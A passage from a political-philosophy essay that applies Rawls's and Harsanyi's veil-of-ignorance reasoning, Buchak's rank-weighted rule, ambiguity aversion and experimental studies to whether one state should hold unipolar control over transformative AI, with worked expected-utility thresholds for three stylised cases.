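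They conclude only that existential risk gives the parties a significant reason to reject the requirement of democracy, not that this reason outweighs every other consideration, such as the importance of equal political liberty for self-respect. They would also permit only systems that meet all of Rawls's other requirements, including liberty of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, so an ordinary dictatorship would not qualify.

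Porter and Gibbons suggest that such risks might also require changes to Rawls's theory of international justice, since a catastrophe would cross borders. They don't work these changes out, but part of their argument seems to apply to control over AI. Rawls allows some people to have less political liberty than others if they would accept this in return for greater protection of their other liberties. If unipolar control reduced the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, as in case 2, outsiders would get substantial protection in return for having no say. The parties therefore shouldn't assume that an equal say for everyone matters more than any gain in safety.

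But a hegemon would struggle to meet the condition that the system be liberal. Porter and Gibbons answer the strains of commitment objection by saying that people can accept less political liberty if the system still secures their fundamental interests. A state with unipolar control could promise to respect outsiders' freedom of conscience, but nobody could make it keep the promise. If a court or another state could do so, control would no longer be unipolar. Their argument therefore supports unequal voting power (such as extra votes for states with more technical expertise) within enforceable limits much better than it supports unchecked control.

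Permanent oppression also counts as an existential catastrophe on their definition, so the parties have to include it in the risks of unipolar control. Suppose that bad government in case 2 would last forever and be severe enough to count. An outsider's total risk under unipolar control would be

0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − *b*),

which is below the 20% risk under shared control only if *b* is above about 0.84. With *b* at 0.5, the total would be 52.5%, so the apparently safer arrangement would be much more dangerous. If a bad government could eventually be removed, its rule might still be intolerable, but it wouldn't add to the existential risk in this way.

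Porter and Gibbons also rely on the idea that societies can try different systems, compare them and abandon the ones that work badly. One country can choose its legislature by lot while its neighbour holds elections. The world can't try unipolar control this way, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent anyone from trying an alternative and refuse to give up control if the experiment failed.

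## What would an expected-utility rule choose?

In 1953, four years before Rawls first published the idea of the original position, John Harsanyi described a very similar choice but used expected utility as the rule. His paper gives the argument in a few lines. According to *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018), Harsanyi's 1955 paper reviews the argument and adds another theorem. He used the argument against Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975).

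### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi begins with a man who prefers capitalism because it makes him rich, while socialism would make him a minor official at best. This is only a personal preference. It would be a moral judgement if he chose without knowing his place in either system. Harsanyi makes this precise with the equiprobability assumption: in a society of *n* people, the person choosing has a 1/*n* chance of being in each position, from best-off to worst-off.

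If *u*₁ is the utility of the first person in that society, *u*₂ that of the second, and *u*ₙ that of the last, the expected utility of joining it is

(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*.

The right-hand side is the society's average utility. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone will therefore choose the society with the highest average. In a group of ten, for example, they would prefer nine people with a utility of 50 and one with zero (an average of 45) to everyone having 44.

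The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar argument in 1945. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, notes that Vickrey's chooser doesn't know their future income but keeps their own tastes, whereas Harsanyi's also takes on the tastes of whoever they become. To judge whether students in a dormitory should eat a lot of fish, Harsanyi would ask how much those students like fish. Likewise, a party choosing who controls AI would have to judge foreign rule by the values of the people living under it, some of whom might hate it even if it made them rich.

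This requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi thinks we can do so, at least roughly, because everyone's preferences follow the same psychological laws, so I would want what you want if I had your biology and life history.

In 1955, Harsanyi added a theorem that doesn't use a veil. It assumes that individual and social preferences both obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. As *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains, some people's utilities could still count for more than others', so equal weights require a further assumption. In the veil argument, they come from the equal chances.

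### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi argues against maximin with the example of someone in New York who is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. Someone who always reasoned like this could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

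Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle with an example. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the otherwise healthy patient would benefit far more.

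Rawls replied in 1974 that his principle is for the basic institutions of a society, not small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answers that a government dividing a health budget among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice as the doctor. He also asks how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply. His answer is good if scale is the only difference between the two kinds of decision.

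The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better defence of Rawls, which is that the parties' agreement is final. Even people who enjoy risk have a reason to be careful, because someone born into a repressive society may never get the chance to gamble again. But dying in a plane crash is final too, and it is still reasonable to fly. Evidence about the odds matters more than finality. Records of millions of flights show that a crash is very unlikely, but there are no such records for states with unipolar control over AI.

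Harsanyi thinks the two theories usually recommend similar policies in practice, and that maximin is sensible only when the policy it selects has nearly the highest expected utility. The economist Kenneth Arrow likewise found no sharp difference between Rawls's position and a modest form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi even recommends maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation, because it requires less information about people's utilities.

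### Whether the parties may use equal chances

Rawls's requirement that probabilities rest on known facts also counts against the equiprobability assumption. The assumption relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence either way. Laplace applied it to drawing a ball from one of two urns with different mixtures of red and black balls. If we don't know which urn it is, we should start by giving each a chance of one half. Rawls thinks the principle is too weak a basis for such an important decision.

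Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that outcome is at least as likely as the other. A person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for such an extreme estimate.

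The example shows that we can describe a choice in terms of probabilities, but not that the probabilities should be equal. Mongin separates two steps in Harsanyi's argument, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances, and finds the second especially easy to criticise. One can accept that impartial people should ignore their own position and use probabilities without accepting that the probabilities must be equal. Different observers could then use different probabilities and rank the same societies differently, so the argument would no longer lead to average utility.

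Both sides also appeal to the parties' descendants. Rawls says that people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves. Peres adds that social norms generally require prudence from those who decide for others. Harsanyi answers that any descendant except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who gave the worst-off too much priority, for instance if the complainer was denied a life-saving drug as a result. Rawls's point seems stronger when the possible loss is political freedom, and Harsanyi's when an overcautious choice would lead to many deaths.

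Rawls considers whether facts about society could justify assuming equal chances. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued that self-interested people would accept utility as the standard for public policy because, over many decisions, each person's gains and losses would tend to even out. Rawls replies that this argument works only if decisions are small and largely independent and no group keeps losing. Removing a tariff on imported food, for example, could permanently weaken landowners and strengthen industry. The choice of who controls transformative AI fits Edgeworth's assumptions even less well, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could determine how later decisions turn out.

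### Two ideals of impartiality

Rawls's best-known criticism of utilitarianism is that it does not take the distinction between persons seriously. It makes sense for me to accept pain at the dentist to avoid a worse toothache later. It doesn't follow that someone may inflict the same pain on Jones to spare Robinson a toothache, because Jones gets nothing in return. Rawls thinks classical utilitarians treat the two cases alike because they imagine a sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's pleasures and pains and adds them up as if they belonged to one person.

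Rawls directs this criticism at the classical view, which maximises total utility. Harsanyi's chooser takes a chance on living one life rather than combining everyone's experiences. Rawls objects that this chooser has no aims of their own. They evaluate each possible life by the values of the person living it, so the utilities in the formula come from *n* different sets of values. Rawls doubts that the average of these utilities is anyone's expectation. He calls such choosers "bare-persons". His own parties don't know their particular aims, but they know that they have some and want to protect their freedom to pursue and revise them.

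A related disagreement concerns the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. It implies that if you prefer outcome A to B and B to C, you would trade B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C were small enough. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this axiom is central to the dispute. The axiom fails if losing one's basic liberties is so bad that no gain in wealth could justify any risk of it.

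On that view, if bad government in case 1 took away outsiders' basic liberties, unipolar control would be unacceptable unless good government were certain. But people often accept tiny risks to very important things. Daskal points out that someone who takes a painkiller for a headache appears to accept a minute risk to their most important projects. He concludes that rejecting continuity can't defend the difference principle, though it might support part of Rawls's first principle.

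Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi reach different conclusions because they want to model different moral ideals, so neither has won. In his view, the dispute is not mainly about how to apply decision theory. Their own texts support him. Harsanyi says in a footnote that the equiprobability assumption can also express the purely moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. Rawls says that appealing to equal chances is an indirect way of stipulating the principle of utility.

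Harsanyi's ideal is to count everyone's interests equally, while Rawls's is to find terms that free people with different aims could each accept. If Moehler is right, the parties couldn't settle whether to maximise average utility by finding a better theory of probability. They would first have to decide what it means to be impartial towards the citizens of different countries.

### The three cases

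In case 1, a party has a 4% chance of being a citizen of the leading state, who gets 100, and a 96% chance of being an outsider, who can expect 10 + 70*b*. The expected utility of unipolar control is

0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × (10 + 70*b*) = 13.6 + 67.2*b*.

Shared control gives everyone 70. Unipolar control is better if 13.6 + 67.2*b* is greater than 70, so *b* must be above about 0.84.

A larger leading state lowers this threshold, because a party is more likely to be one of its citizens. India and China each have about 17% of the world's people. With a leading state of that size, the expected utility of unipolar control is

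0.17 × 100 + 0.83 × (10 + 70*b*) = 25.3 + 58.1*b*,

which is greater than 70 if *b* is above about 0.77.

In case 2, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95% under unipolar control and 80% under shared control. With a leading state of 4% again, unipolar control is better if

0.95 × (13.6 + 67.2*b*) > 0.8 × 70 = 56.

Dividing both sides by 0.95 gives 13.6 + 67.2*b* > 58.95, so *b* must be above about 0.67. The safety advantage makes up for a larger chance of bad government.

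In case 3, these chances are the other way round, and unipolar control is better only if

0.8 × (13.6 + 67.2*b*) > 0.95 × 70 = 66.5.

Even if good government is certain, the left-hand side is only 0.8 × 80.8 = 64.64, so shared control is better for any value of *b*.

| Unipolar control is better if *b* is above | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility, leading state with 4% of people | 0.84 | 0.67 | No value |
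| Average utility, leading state with 17% of people | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| Difference principle, applied to outsiders' expected prospects | 0.86 | 0.70 | No value |

If the leading state has 4% of the world's population, average utility and the difference principle give almost the same answers. Nearly everyone is an outsider, so the average for the world is close to the average for outsiders, who are the worst-off group. In case 1, the two principles disagree only if *b* is between about 0.84 and 0.86, and nobody could estimate *b* that precisely.

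Maximin over outcomes differs from both principles much more than they differ from each other. If *b* is 0.9 in case 1, unipolar control has an expected utility of about 74 and gives outsiders an expected 73, so both principles favour it over a guaranteed 70. Maximin over outcomes still rejects it, and gives no answer in cases 2 and 3. The main disagreement is therefore over how to treat uncertainty about the leader's conduct and about catastrophe, and much less over whether to maximise the average or help the worst-off.

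This near-agreement depends on the leading group being small. Suppose that a coalition with two thirds of the world's people had the place of the leading state in case 1. Even if every outsider were certain to get 10, the average would be

⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 10 = 70,

the same as under shared control. With any larger coalition, average utility would favour domination of the remaining minority. The difference principle would still require *b* to be above 0.86, because it doesn't let gains for the coalition's citizens make up for the losses of outsiders. Here the distinction between persons has a large practical effect.

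The equiprobability assumption covers only the parties' chance of belonging to the leading state, so it doesn't determine *b*. If they also applied the principle of insufficient reason to the leader's conduct, *b* would be one half and unipolar control in case 1 would be worth 13.6 + 33.6 = 47.2. Shared control would then win in all three cases, whether the leading state had 4% or 17% of the world's people. Someone who followed Harsanyi would therefore need positive evidence that the leader was likely to govern well before accepting unipolar control.

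### How much extra resources are worth

The numbers in the example should already reflect the fact that extra money matters less to someone who is rich. If they measured resources instead, the parties would first have to convert them into utility. Suppose that utility is the square root of resources, so that a person needs four times as much to be twice as well off. In case 1, the expected utility of unipolar control is then

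0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × [8.94*b* + 3.16(1 − *b*)] = 3.44 + 5.55*b*,

while shared control is worth √70, or 8.37. The threshold for *b* rises from 0.84 to about 0.89. It rises further if resources lose their value faster.

| Utility of resources *x* | Average utility: *b* must be above | Difference principle: *b* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| √*x* | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| log *x* | 0.93 | 0.94 |
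| −1/*x* | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The second column applies the same utilities to outsiders' prospects. Rawls accepts that average utility can come close to the difference principle in this way, at least for economic benefits. He thinks people in the original position might be so averse to risk that the two principles would differ little in practice, and he would then prefer the difference principle because it is simpler.

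In case 2, where a catastrophe is possible, using square roots lowers the threshold slightly, from 0.67 to about 0.65. The step from 0 to 10 grows relative to the step from 10 to 70, so avoiding catastrophe matters more compared with avoiding bad government. Someone who thinks resources lose their value quickly should therefore be more cautious about an untrustworthy leader in case 1 but slightly more willing to accept one for the sake of safety in case 2.

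Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about whether choices between gambles reveal how much people value things. Rawls worries that utilities derived from such choices partly reflect people's taste for risk, which shouldn't affect what justice requires. Harsanyi replies that people take unfavourable gambles because of what the prizes mean to them. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that $1,000 is at least a thousand times as important to them as $5. But people may also buy lottery tickets because they enjoy gambling. It would be safer for the parties to ask directly how much a richer life under a foreign government would be worth.

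In 1928, Frank Ramsey calculated that utilitarianism could require people to save more than half of national income. In his discussion of saving for future generations, Harsanyi gives three reasons why he thinks such results exaggerate how much later generations gain from extra wealth. New technology can make old investments useless, as railways did with canals. A higher income brings less status when everyone else's income rises too. And people who inherit great wealth may lose interest in serious work.

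The last two reasons apply directly to an economy that AI has made very rich. Suppose good unipolar government would be worth only 72 to outsiders, rather than 80, because most of the additional wealth added little to their lives. The expected utility of unipolar control in case 1 would then be 13.6 + 59.52*b*, and *b* would have to be above about 0.95 for the rule to choose it. A small change in the value of abundance therefore affects the answer more than replacing average utility with the difference principle.

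### People who might never exist

The calculations so far have assumed a fixed number of people, but a catastrophe could prevent future people from being born. Rawls contrasts maximising average utility with the classical principle of maximising total utility. The two agree when the population is fixed. When it can grow, the classical principle favours adding people as long as the average falls slowly enough, even if it becomes very low. For example, 8 billion people with a utility of 70 each have a total of 560 billion, while 80 billion people with 10 each have a total of 800 billion. Rawls thinks the parties would reject the classical principle because they care about their own prospects, not the total.

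This assumes that the parties know they will exist. If they instead had an equal chance of being any possible person, including people who might never be born, a larger population would improve their chance of having a life. If never existing counted as 0, their expected utility would be the total utility of everyone who lived divided by the fixed number of possible people, so they would rank options by total utility.

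To see how this affects control over AI, suppose eight billion people are alive now and 72 billion more will live later unless there is a catastrophe. The later people would live under the same arrangement, with the same proportion in the leading state and the same *b*. People who die in the catastrophe have already lived part of their lives, so they get 35 rather than 0.

If the parties are certain to exist and maximise the average utility of everyone who ever lives, unipolar control is better in case 2 if

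0.95 × (13.6 + 67.2*b*) + 0.05 × 35 > 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 35,

which requires *b* to be above about 0.76. If the parties might be any of the 80 billion possible people, the average after a catastrophe is only 8 × 35/80 = 3.5, because 72 billion of them never live. Replacing 35 with 3.5 lowers the threshold to about 0.68. In case 3, unipolar control is better for parties who are certain to exist if *b* is above about 0.94, but no value is high enough for parties who might never exist. Including possible people therefore makes the safer arrangement more attractive in both cases.

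The main objection to including possible people is that those who are never born don't miss anything, so it is unclear why the parties should count not existing as a loss. Including them also brings back the problem with maximising total welfare. A hegemon could justify its rule by creating enormous numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living, perhaps as digital minds.

Leaving possible people out also has an implication that many people would find hard to accept. Parties who maximise the average have no reason to prefer a future with 72 billion good lives to one in which humanity dies out peacefully after the present generation, if the average is the same. The veil can't settle whether to include possible people, because someone has to decide whom the parties represent before they start to choose.

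## Is there a reasonable rule between the two?

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule between maximin and expected utility that gives bad outcomes extra weight but lets large enough gains elsewhere outweigh them. In experiments, most groups have preferred a different compromise, guaranteeing everyone a minimum income and then maximizing the average.

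### Weighting outcomes by rank

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a risky start-up. The start-up job has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so someone who maximises expected utility would slightly prefer it.

We can get the same figure by starting with the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The person is certain of at least 1. They have an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2, and a 1% chance of another 1:

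1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak replaces each probability *p* with *r*(*p*), where the risk function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². The 80% chance then counts as 0.64, the 30% chance as 0.09 and the 1% chance as 0.0001, so the start-up is worth only about 3.1 and the person keeps the stable job.

In general, let *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ be the utilities of the outcomes from worst to best, and let *p*ₖ be the chance of getting at least *u*ₖ. The value of the gamble is

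*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is 0 whenever *p* is below 1, only the worst outcome counts, so the rule is maximin.

Buchak thinks people can rationally have very different attitudes to risk, so she needs a reason to give all the parties the same one. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but ease a pulled muscle slightly. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She argues that when we don't know what risks someone would accept, we should choose for them with the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Parties who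 do this will give more weight to the interests of people who are worse off.

Buchak doesn't think people in the original position should be as cautious as maximin requires. Anyone who would have done better under another arrangement can ask for a justification, though people who end up badly off can ask for a stronger one. The better-off could fairly easily accept 20 units less so that the worse-off had 10 more, but perhaps not 2,000 less. This is convincing if the units are income. If the 10 units stood for a basic liberty, many people would disagree, and she allows that a requirement about liberties might come before her rule.

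### The three cases

In case 1, a party under unipolar control is certain of at least 10. The chance of getting at least 80 is 0.96*b* + 0.04, which covers outsiders under a good government and all the leading state's citizens. The chance of getting 100 is 0.04. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², unipolar control is worth

10 + 70(0.96*b* + 0.04)² + 20 × 0.04² = 10 + 70(0.96*b* + 0.04)² + 0.032.

Shared control is worth 70, so unipolar control is better only if *b* is above about 0.92.

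Buchak doesn't specify the most cautious reasonable attitude, and she doubts that anyone could draw a precise line. The table therefore includes a more cautious function, *p*³.

| Unipolar control is better if *b* is above | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*(*p*) = *p* (expected utility) | 0.84 | 0.67 | No value |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0.92 | 0.74 | No value |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*³ | 0.95 | 0.76 | No value |

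More cautious parties need more evidence that the leader would govern well. They still accept a less trustworthy leader in case 2 than in case 1, because unipolar control is safer in case 2.

Buchak's rule protects minorities better than average utility does, but only up to a point. Take the coalition with two thirds of the world's people, whose members get 100 each while outsiders get 10. Its rule matched shared control on average utility, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*² it is worth only

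10 + 90 × (⅔)² = 50,

so the parties would reject it. If the coalition had 82% of the world's people, the figure would be about 70.5, and they would accept it. The remaining 18% would then live under a bad government so that everyone else could be richer.

### Two objections to Buchak's argument

Buchak considers parties who know what each arrangement leads to and are uncertain only about who they will be. Parties choosing who controls AI are also uncertain about what the leader will do. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her approach faces problems when both kinds of uncertainty are present. In his example, Cat and Dan face two options, and the outcome of each depends on something as unpredictable as a coin toss.

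| | Heads: Cat | Heads: Dan | Tails: Cat | Tails: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | 32 | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| Option D | 32 | 28 | 60 | 32 |

Option D is better for Cat, who gets 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56. It is also better for Dan, who gets 28 or 32 instead of 32 or 24. Now suppose that society applies Buchak's rule to the distribution after each result of the toss, and then applies it again to the toss itself. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the worse of two equally likely outcomes has a weight of three quarters, and so does the worse-off of two people. Option C is worth 32 either way. Option D is worth 29 on heads and 39 on tails, and

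¾ × 29 + ¼ × 39 = 31.5.

Society would therefore choose C, although Cat and Dan would both prefer D.

An egalitarian could defend this choice by saying that inequality is bad even when it is bad for nobody. Buchak can't, because she holds that only the interests of individuals matter and that we should be able to justify the choice to each of them. Nebel considers other ways to apply her rule under uncertainty. He argues that the version that follows from her appeal to the veil can also go against everyone's preferences, and can even guarantee a worse distribution.

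This weakens Buchak's argument for her rule but makes little difference to case 1. The formula for case 1 treated a party's identity and the leader's conduct as one gamble. If we instead apply the rule to the distribution first and then to the leader's conduct, the threshold rises only from about 0.92 to 0.93, because 96% of people are outsiders, who all do well or badly together.

The other objection concerns what the parties know. Buchak adopts Harsanyi's equiprobability assumption without arguing for it. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that the parties can use it for Rawls's question only if they know how many people would be in each social class under each principle. He doubts that anyone could know this for every principle. Buchak argued in 2023 that having this knowledge wouldn't make the parties less impartial. Weithman replies that impartiality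 isn't enough for choosing a society's first principles. He thinks the original position must also express more demanding moral ideals, which exclude this knowledge.

The 4% in case 1 is knowledge of this kind. Parties behind a thick veil wouldn't know whether the leading state was the size of the United States or India. This matters little for a single state, since raising its population share from 4% to 17% lowers the threshold only from 0.92 to 0.91. It matters much more for a coalition, because the parties would reject one with two thirds of the world's people and accept one with 82%. Without knowing the coalition's size, they couldn't use Buchak's rule to decide.

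### A leader whose conduct nobody can forecast

The parties also lack a reliable estimate of *b*. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) proposes a compromise between Rawls's parties, who have no probabilities, and Harsanyi's, who have exact ones. Its parties have some idea of the probabilities but aren't sure of them.

Stefánsson compares a coin you know is fair with one you know has either two heads or two tails. You have no more reason to expect heads than tails from either coin, yet many people would pay more for a bet on the fair one. This preference for known chances is called ambiguity aversion, and experimenters have found it in students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a reasonable form of risk aversion. Anyone who accepts Buchak's argument for caution should therefore accept it behind the veil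 too. In his model, this leads to a form of egalitarianism that differs from the theories of Rawls, Harsanyi and Buchak.

A state with unipolar control would resemble the second coin, because no such state has ever existed. Suppose the parties find two forecasts for case 1 equally plausible, an optimistic one in which *b* is 1 and a pessimistic one in which it is 0.7. The expected utility of unipolar control is 80.8 on the first and 60.6 on the second. The average is 70.7, slightly more than the 70 from shared control. If the parties instead gave the pessimistic forecast a weight of three quarters, unipolar control would be worth about 65.7 and they would choose shared control. This calculation is much simpler than Stefánsson's theory, but it shows how doubt about a forecast can matter even when the average favours unipolar control.

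Ambiguity aversion counts against any arrangement with unpredictable results, and shared control over transformative AI is also untested. In case 1, shared control has a known value only because the example assigns it one. Its treatment of outsiders would probably be easier to predict than a single state's, at least if outsiders had an effective say. But its safety might be no easier to predict, so ambiguity aversion supports shared control less strongly in cases 2 and 3.

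Stefánsson acknowledges that his result could also make people doubt the veil. If small changes in how the parties treat uncertainty lead to different principles, we can't tell from the veil alone which principle is right.

### What people choose in experiments

Several researchers have placed people behind an artificial veil. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes experiments with groups of five students in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Poland. Each group could choose, by unanimous agreement, to maximize the minimum income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed floor, or the average with a limit on inequality. In most sessions, the experimenters then assigned each member an income at random from a distribution that fitted the group's principle, and paid them accordingly. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

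Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose the highest minimum income, which was the experimenters' version of Rawls's difference principle. Ten chose the highest average income, as Harsanyi would have expected. About three quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. In their discussions, participants wanted to make sure nobody starved, but worried that a high floor would discourage work. Many saw a ceiling on incomes as an unnecessary limit on ambition.

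Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote Hare's comparison with insurance to explain the result. People insure their houses because losing a home with no money to replace it would be a calamity, but they don't try to make their worst possible outcome as good as it can be, whatever the cost. Rawls later accepted a similar principle as reasonable, though he still preferred his own. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014) quotes his introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, where he allows a liberal theory to replace the difference principle with a guarantee of sufficient means for everyone.

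The groups set fairly modest floors. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the North American sites, just above the experimenters' poverty level of $10,000, and about $19,700 in Poland. The same principle was the most popular in Poland, which is impressive because the country was under communist rule at the time. But the participants knew their own talents, class and nationality, and were choosing only incomes. Students who accept a modest floor for income might want much stronger protection against a foreign government.

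Other experiments have produced more utilitarian choices. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants, some of whom reasoned behind a veil before they faced a moral dilemma. Those who had used the veil made more utilitarian choices than those who had not in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real decision between a more effective charity and a less effective one. Huang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including anchoring and a general habit of taking other people's perspectives.

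These results don't necessarily conflict with the preference for a floor. When someone will die whatever the decision, no option guarantees everyone an acceptable minimum, so it makes sense to save more people. Cases 2 and 3 are similar, since both arrangements could end in catastrophe. The experiments therefore somewhat support choosing the safer arrangement in those cases, but they provide little evidence about a choice between wealth and political freedom.

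Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil directly to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. In five online studies with 2,508 participants in total, each person harvested trees in a group of four, with help from an AI assistant. Some positions had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or maximise the group's total harvest. Only some knew their position when they chose.

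In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were between about two and nine times as high for people behind the veil. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants' choices seemed to depend more on fairness than on attitudes to risk. In the first study, mentioning fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained about 6.5%. If this holds more generally, people's choices behind a veil are poor evidence about which risk function they would use, so we can't use them to determine how cautious Buchak's parties should be.

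Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants new positions and asked whether they would make the same choice again. In the second study, 66% of people who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept to that choice when it would cost them money, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. This suggests that the veil can make people more willing to honour an agreement after they learn their position. But the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and the other players were really computer programs. Participants chose whom the AI should help, but they had no option with a guaranteed floor and were not asked whether one person should have the power to make that choice for the whole group.

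Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents chose the highest average above a floor in 29 of 33 groups, compared with 23 of 34 groups in the human baseline. But the results depended on the models and language used. Groups of Chinese models chose the highest minimum in 14 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 33 for American models. English-speaking agents agreed on the floor rule in 30 of 34 groups, while Spanish-speaking agents did so in 17 of 34 and often failed to agree on any rule. A government therefore couldn't treat the answers of its own country's models as a neutral judgment from behind the veil of ignorance.

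Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes a way to study this problem. A language model has no nationality or social class, but its training data represents some groups much better than others. Neuman suggests comparing a model's judgements when it has no assigned identity, when researchers assign it one, and when they tell it that it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Using fictional groups would help show whether the model was responding to people's circumstances or to familiar labels. Neuman also wants to compare models with people from different backgrounds. The paper sets out a research design and reports no results.

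None of these experiments asked people to choose rules for the whole world without knowing their nationality. A closer test would describe several fictional countries, one of which might gain unipolar control, and assign participants to them only after they had chosen the terms. A clear result would be useful evidence about which terms people could accept in good faith, but it wouldn't prove that those terms were just, since a popular principle can still be wrong.

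### Could one state guarantee a minimum?

Like Hare's proposal, the floor rule rejects unipolar control in case 1 if the minimum is, say, 50. Suppose, though, that the leading state could guarantee outsiders 50 even under a bad government. Unipolar control would then pass, and its expected utility would be

0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × [80*b* + 50(1 − *b*)] = 52 + 28.8*b*.

This exceeds 70 if *b* is above about 0.63, compared with 0.84 without the guarantee. With Buchak's rule and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the threshold falls from 0.92 to about 0.81. So the parties would need much less trust in the leader if they could rely on the minimum.

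In cases 2 and 3, where neither arrangement can guarantee a minimum, the parties could instead choose the one less likely to leave them below 50. They would then choose unipolar control in case 2 if *b* was above about 0.84, and shared control in case 3 whatever the value of *b*.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants could rely on the floor because the experimenters paid it and no participant could take it back. Under unipolar control, no independent party could guarantee outsiders a floor. The leading state could give them land, hospitals and money in advance, but it could take these back later unless other countries were strong enough to stop it, in which case its control would not be unipolar.

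A limit inside the leading state is more promising. Its constitution could give foreigners rights to a minimum income and self-government, and its courts could stop the government from violating those rights. This is compatible with unipolar control, since the courts belong to the state. Such a limit might protect outsiders well against a single bad government. But the state's own citizens could amend the constitution, and outsiders would have no vote on the amendment. Engineers might also build the limit into the AI systems, but this would guarantee it only if the state could never retrain or replace those systems.

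Unipolar control could therefore make a bad outcome less likely, but it probably couldn't offer a minimum that the leader was unable to withdraw. The floor rule might still allow one state to have much more power than any other, as long as other states could enforce the minimum. They would need the means to enforce it before that state gained a decisive strategic advantage, because afterwards it could refuse.

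## Can real uncertainty about who will lead replace the veil?

Nobody yet knows which state, if any, will gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this situation to a veil of ignorance. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both would have a selfish reason to agree, since a state would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of all of it. A state that has already won no longer has this reason.

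MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same is true within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will do more to keep that power, and restrictions may come too late.

If real uncertainty works this way, governments might agree to share control over AI without accepting any of Rawls's moral premises.

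### What a chance of winning is worth

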